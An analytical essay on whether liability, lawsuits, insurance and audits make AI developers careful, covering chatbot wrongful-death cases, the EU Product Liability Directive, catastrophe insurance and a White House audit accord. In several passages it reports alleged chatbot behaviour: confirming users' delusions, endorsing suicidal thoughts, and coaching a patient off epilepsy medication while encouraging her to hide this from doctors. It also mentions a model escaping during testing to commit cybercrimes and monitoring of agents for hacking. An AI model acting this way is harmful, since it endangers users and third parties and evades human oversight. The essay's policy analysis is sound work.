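Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can cost a developer money even if it keeps all its customers after a failure. In the reputation formula (*mq* ≥ *rg*), the threat of losing customers makes a firm careful only if it has enough profit to lose. Liability reduces the amount of profit needed to make the firm careful.

Suppose that when people discover a firm's carelessness, the firm also has to pay damages of *L*, a year after it saved the money. The chance of this is *q* each year, so the expected damages are worth *qL*/(1 + *r*) today. Carelessness then gains the firm only *g* − *qL*/(1 + *r*) a year, and safety pays when

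*mq* ≥ *r*(*g* − *qL*/(1 + *r*)).

If a firm's discount rate is 10%, carelessness saves it 10 a year and the chance of discovery is 2%, then without liability it needs an annual profit of 50 to have a financial reason to be careful. Damages of 275 lower the required profit to 25, and damages of 550 remove the gain from carelessness even for a firm with no reputation premium.

| Chance per year of discovery | Profit needed without liability | Damages that remove the need for any profit |
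|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 11 |
| 50% | 2 | 22 |
| 10% | 10 | 110 |
| 2% | 50 | 550 |

Damages normally grow with the harm, while the reputation formula doesn't include the size of the harm. Courts can also award damages to people who were never customers. But liability, like reputation, depends on someone discovering the harm, and no award, however large, can deter harm that nobody ever discovers.

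Courts usually make a firm pay only for the harm that a victim proves. If only one case in 50 comes to light, the firm would have to pay 50 times the harm in that case to bear the full cost of its carelessness. American juries can add punitive damages, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that these should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. At that ratio, the firm pays ten times the harm in total, which covers the full cost only if at least one case in ten comes to light.

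The firm also has to be able to pay the damages. If its only wealth is its future profit, and its customers stay, it can pay 550 only if it earns at least 50 a year. That is the same profit at which the fear of losing every customer would have been enough to discipline it. Damages can therefore make up for customers who don't react, but only if the firm has the money to pay them.

### What a victim has to prove

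In an American civil case, the victim generally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. In the earlier example of a chatbot that causes 5,000 extra cases of depression, no depressed user could show this, so the developer would pay nothing. A user relying on statistics alone could win only if the chatbot had at least doubled the rate of depression.

Even Vioxx fell slightly short of the "more likely than not" standard for causation. In the trial that ended its sale, the drug accounted for about 48% of the heart attacks, strokes and similar events among the patients who took it. Merck still agreed to settle, because some patients had stronger cases than the average and no company wants to try thousands of lawsuits one by one.

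Other victims know what kind of product hurt them but not who made it. In 1980 California's highest court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy sue its makers without identifying the one responsible, and divided the damages among them by market share. Courts have mostly refused to apply this rule to other products, so it is unlikely to help someone who lost money to a fake video made with an unknown AI tool.

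The law is more helpful when a deployer's name is on the product. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component. A patient misled by a clinic's chatbot could then sue the company that trained the model. This would weaken the assumption in Tsoy's model that only deployers lose money from accidents. Sharkey also thinks lawsuits produce information. Drug companies know far more about their products than the FDA can find out by itself. The risk of being sued for failing to warn patients gives them a reason to keep testing after approval, though not always a strong enough one, as Vioxx shows.

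### Whether lawsuits add anything

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that liability may not be worth its cost for widely sold products, such as cars and drugs, where customers and regulators already keep firms careful. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after its contaminated juice killed one person and made about sixty ill in 1996. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly, even though the drivers may have been at fault. Lawsuits use up more than a dollar in legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim.

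Polinsky and Shavell looked for evidence that lawsuits had made products safer in three industries:

| Product | What happened to liability | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Manufacturers' costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accidents became rarer, but more slowly than before |
| A childhood vaccine | Lawsuits rose from about two a year to 217 | The vaccine stayed the same |
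| Cars | Liability grew between 1950 and 1988 | A statistical study found no effect on deaths |

In five case studies of vehicle faults, manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to the threat to their reputations, although lawsuits may have sped up some of the changes.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that Polinsky and Shavell's evidence is far too little to justify abolishing a whole body of law. They consider aircraft and vaccines odd examples because much of what an aircraft needs to fly also stops it from crashing, and biology limits how far a company can redesign a vaccine. Polinsky and Shavell set aside a 1983 study, based on interviews with executives of large firms, which found that product liability influenced designs more than regulation or reputation did. It also found that firms often couldn't tell what the courts wanted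 from them.

Goldberg and Zipursky also point out that customers react late. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them. Lawsuits often uncover the facts that journalists report and customers respond to, so abolishing them might weaken market discipline too. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this can happen, but don't give it much weight.

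Neither side studied anything like a chatbot, but Polinsky and Shavell's exceptions fit AI well. They expect markets to respond weakly to harm that is hard to trace, appears years later, or stays hidden. They find a stronger case for liability when a firm harms people who aren't its customers, because that harm doesn't reduce its sales. They also assume that regulators check the product, as the FDA checks drugs, but no agency reviews chatbots this way. Their reasoning therefore supports lawsuits against AI developers more than it undermines them.

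But they warn that a court may overlook a useful safety measure, as customers did, because nobody knows how well it works. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises a related worry about new products, which may be safer overall than what they replace but still cause unfamiliar kinds of harm. If juries punish unfamiliar harm more severely, a developer could lose in court over a medical chatbot that made fewer mistakes than the doctors it assisted.

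### The chatbot death cases

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, faced the first of these lawsuits to become widely known. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including that the app was a defective product. That November the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They didn't publish the terms, so other parents learned little from the outcome, and no jury decided whether the product was defective.

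OpenAI faces many more cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames any harm partly on his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Courts coordinate cases to handle shared evidence and legal questions once, which makes it cheaper for each family to continue.

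Some of the people suing never used the product, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing another chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and a lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop that suit in federal court and that Adams's estate has a separate case in California. In September 2026, survivors of a school shooting in Canada filed 30 suits alleging that ChatGPT had helped the attacker plan it, according to *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026).

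The Bowen Wan case shows how much a chat log can reveal. Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, asked ChatGPT in January 2026 about reducing her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o wrote a schedule that took her dose to zero in about 25 days and sometimes encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died in February, and a medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that *The New York Times* read her chat history and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. Without the log, her doctors might have concluded that she had stopped taking her pills on her own. No court has ruled on the allegations.

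Her parents' lawyers also compare two of OpenAI's published rules. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, ChatGPT must refuse to reproduce copyrighted text whatever the user says, but its guidance against giving regulated medical advice carries less authority. The lawyers say this proves OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit. It may also be a sign that liability works, since publishers have money and lawyers and can show a court the copied page. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a firm ban on discussing medication would also stop useful answers.

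It is hard to tell which product changes the lawsuits caused. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, long before Wan's parents filed their case, though other families had already sued over the same model. Journalists, legislators and regulators were also pressing OpenAI and Character.AI at the time. Character.AI's ban is the best evidence that outside pressure achieved something customers would not have, because the ban turned away some of the company's most devoted users.

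Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about how safe its products were. Such a charge is easier to prove in one respect, because a state that sues over a misleading claim generally doesn't have to show that the chatbot caused a particular death. But a developer can reduce its risk of being sued this way by promising less, which would leave customers with even less information.

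### Europe's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Developers replace their models so often that the directive should soon cover nearly all the models on sale. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects even if they were careful. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so a developer can't always leave a deployer to pay the damages.

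The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, was likely. These rules should help people like Wan's parents, who have a chat log but can't examine the model. They don't help the 5,000 people with depression, because the chatbot is still an unlikely cause in each case.

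The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and lost data. It doesn't cover discrimination by software that screens job applicants, or purely financial losses, such as a fine that follows bad tax advice. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help victims of AI sue over a wider range of harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

It isn't clear whether bad advice from a chatbot counts as a defect, and European courts will have to decide. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a painful reaction, and the court decided that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. OpenAI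 could argue that ChatGPT's answers are information too. A victim could reply that the software that produced the answer is defective, whereas the newspaper's printing press was not.

### When insurers make their clients safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers make about 90% of all payments to people who win or settle injury claims. Insurance could therefore undo the incentive that liability creates, because a firm whose insurer pays for accidents has less reason to prevent them. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect, which economists call moral hazard.

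Insurers can charge careless clients more, make them pay part of each claim, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, which gives buyers information they couldn't collect themselves. But insurers sometimes undermine safety. Trout describes cases in which they underpriced policies to win business, accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions, or encouraged clients to hide information that might be used in court.

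Insurance should help most when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a firm is worth 100 and has a 1% chance each year of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 10 a year, but the firm can't lose more than 100, so its expected loss is only 1. A safety programme that costs 3 a year and halves the risk would save the firm 0.5 a year, so the firm won't adopt it. If the law made the firm insure against the full 1,000, the premium would be about 10 a year. The safety programme would cut that to about 5, and the firm would gain by adopting it.

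Insurance can improve an AI developer's safety only if the law requires it and the insurer can tell whether the developer's safety programme reduces risk. The developer would otherwise save money by going uninsured. Trout cites research on environmental accidents that found that firms with few assets take more risks, and that compulsory insurance can improve the results.

Trout expects insurance to do less to prevent everyday mistakes that hurt a product's own users, because customers and ordinary liability already give firms some reason to avoid them. He thinks it could help most with rare disasters that hurt outsiders, such as a model escaping during testing and committing serious cybercrimes. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was a milder version of this.

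### Why rare catastrophes are hard to insure

Insurers normally set prices by looking at past claims, but rare disasters produce almost none. Suppose one developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster and another has a 2% chance. A fair annual premium would be $50 million for the first and $200 million for the second. The safer developer has a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years, and the more dangerous one has an 82% chance. An insurer would therefore learn very little from ten years without a disaster about which developer was safer, and neither developer will be selling the same models for that long.

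An insurer can also run out of money. House fires mostly happen one at a time, so the premiums from thousands of intact houses pay for the few that burn. A flaw in one widely used model could hurt thousands of businesses on the same day, and an insurer that covered many of them would have to pay them all at once. Competition increases this risk, because an insurer that charges too little to cover a rare disaster looks more successful than its careful rivals until the disaster happens.

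Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer for the largest developers, preferably one that they own together, and a law requiring them to buy catastrophe cover. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it owns alone, because the company would still bear the risk. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement. They must carry insurance, and if an accident at one plant costs more than its policy covers, all of them help to pay, so each has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

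A shared insurer of this kind would be owned by the companies it was meant to discipline, and it would have no competitor whose prices could show that its own were wrong. Trout's case for it is also theoretical, since nobody has yet priced the risk of an AI catastrophe and been proved right. No insurer could pay for the worst disasters people fear, such as one that kills most of its customers.

Ordinary insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. In 2025 several large American insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A small business that uses a chatbot may therefore be uninsured for what the chatbot tells customers. If the business knows about the exclusion, it could become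 more careful about which model it buys.

Specialist insurers offer some cover instead. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began in 2025 to sell policies that pay when an AI product performs much worse than expected. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests AI agents against its own safety standard before it insures the businesses that sell or use them. These policies suit frequent, fairly small mistakes, which Trout thinks insurers can do least about. Among the developers themselves, OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, according to an October 2025 report in the *Financial Times*. That is less than three days of OpenAI's current revenue, and one person familiar with the policy put the cover much lower.

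### What the White House accord promises

An independent audit can find a fault before it hurts anyone, which neither a lawsuit nor an insurance claim can do. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. They agreed to monitor their models, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to have a board committee oversee the results. The accord has no legal force and no penalties, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains, though President Trump called it morally binding.

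In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their own safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore choose its auditor a month before it settles what the auditor will check, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

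The auditors will examine the companies' controls rather than decide whether a model is safe. If a developer has a system that watches its agents for attempts to break into other computers, an auditor can test whether it raises an alarm when it should. But an audit of existing controls might find nothing wrong even if the developer never built a system to watch for dangerous medical advice. The accord names some areas to monitor, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems unexpectedly. It leaves out most of what the chatbot lawsuits are about, and it sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Even with a common method, auditors may struggle to keep up because AI systems are changing faster than the ways of evaluating them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

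Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the audit results go to the board committee. Directors who read that a safeguard has failed will find it harder to claim ignorance in court, so a private report can still make a company more careful. But the accord doesn't guarantee customers, insurers or regulators a copy, so the audits can't help anyone choose between developers unless the companies publish their results.

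### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

Anthropic has gone further than the accord by inviting "embedded evaluators" into the company, with access much like an employee's. They could watch a model in training and talk to staff, whereas most outside testers see only a finished model. The first is the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has objected in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the developer. Anthropic concedes that the rules on access, reporting and funding are still unsettled, and is discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

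Evaluators' access can also depend on what employees feel free to say. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says it is completing contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less from staff who fear being fired for talking.

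Financial auditors have had the same conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after concealing huge debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, made the audit committee of each company's board responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a body to inspect auditors. The White House accord also relies on a board committee, but it doesn't restrict an auditor's other business or require anyone to inspect the auditor's work.

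The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). Factories there had to have their pollution measured every year, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Under this system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

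For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money or from the repeated measurements.

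AI developers could copy much of this by paying into a common fund that chose and paid their auditors. Repeating an audit to check it would be harder, because two evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model is deceptive, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. Few organisations have the skill to evaluate the most advanced models, so random assignment wouldn't stop an evaluator from assessing the same six companies repeatedly. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster could also employ the auditors, since it would lose money if they were too lenient.
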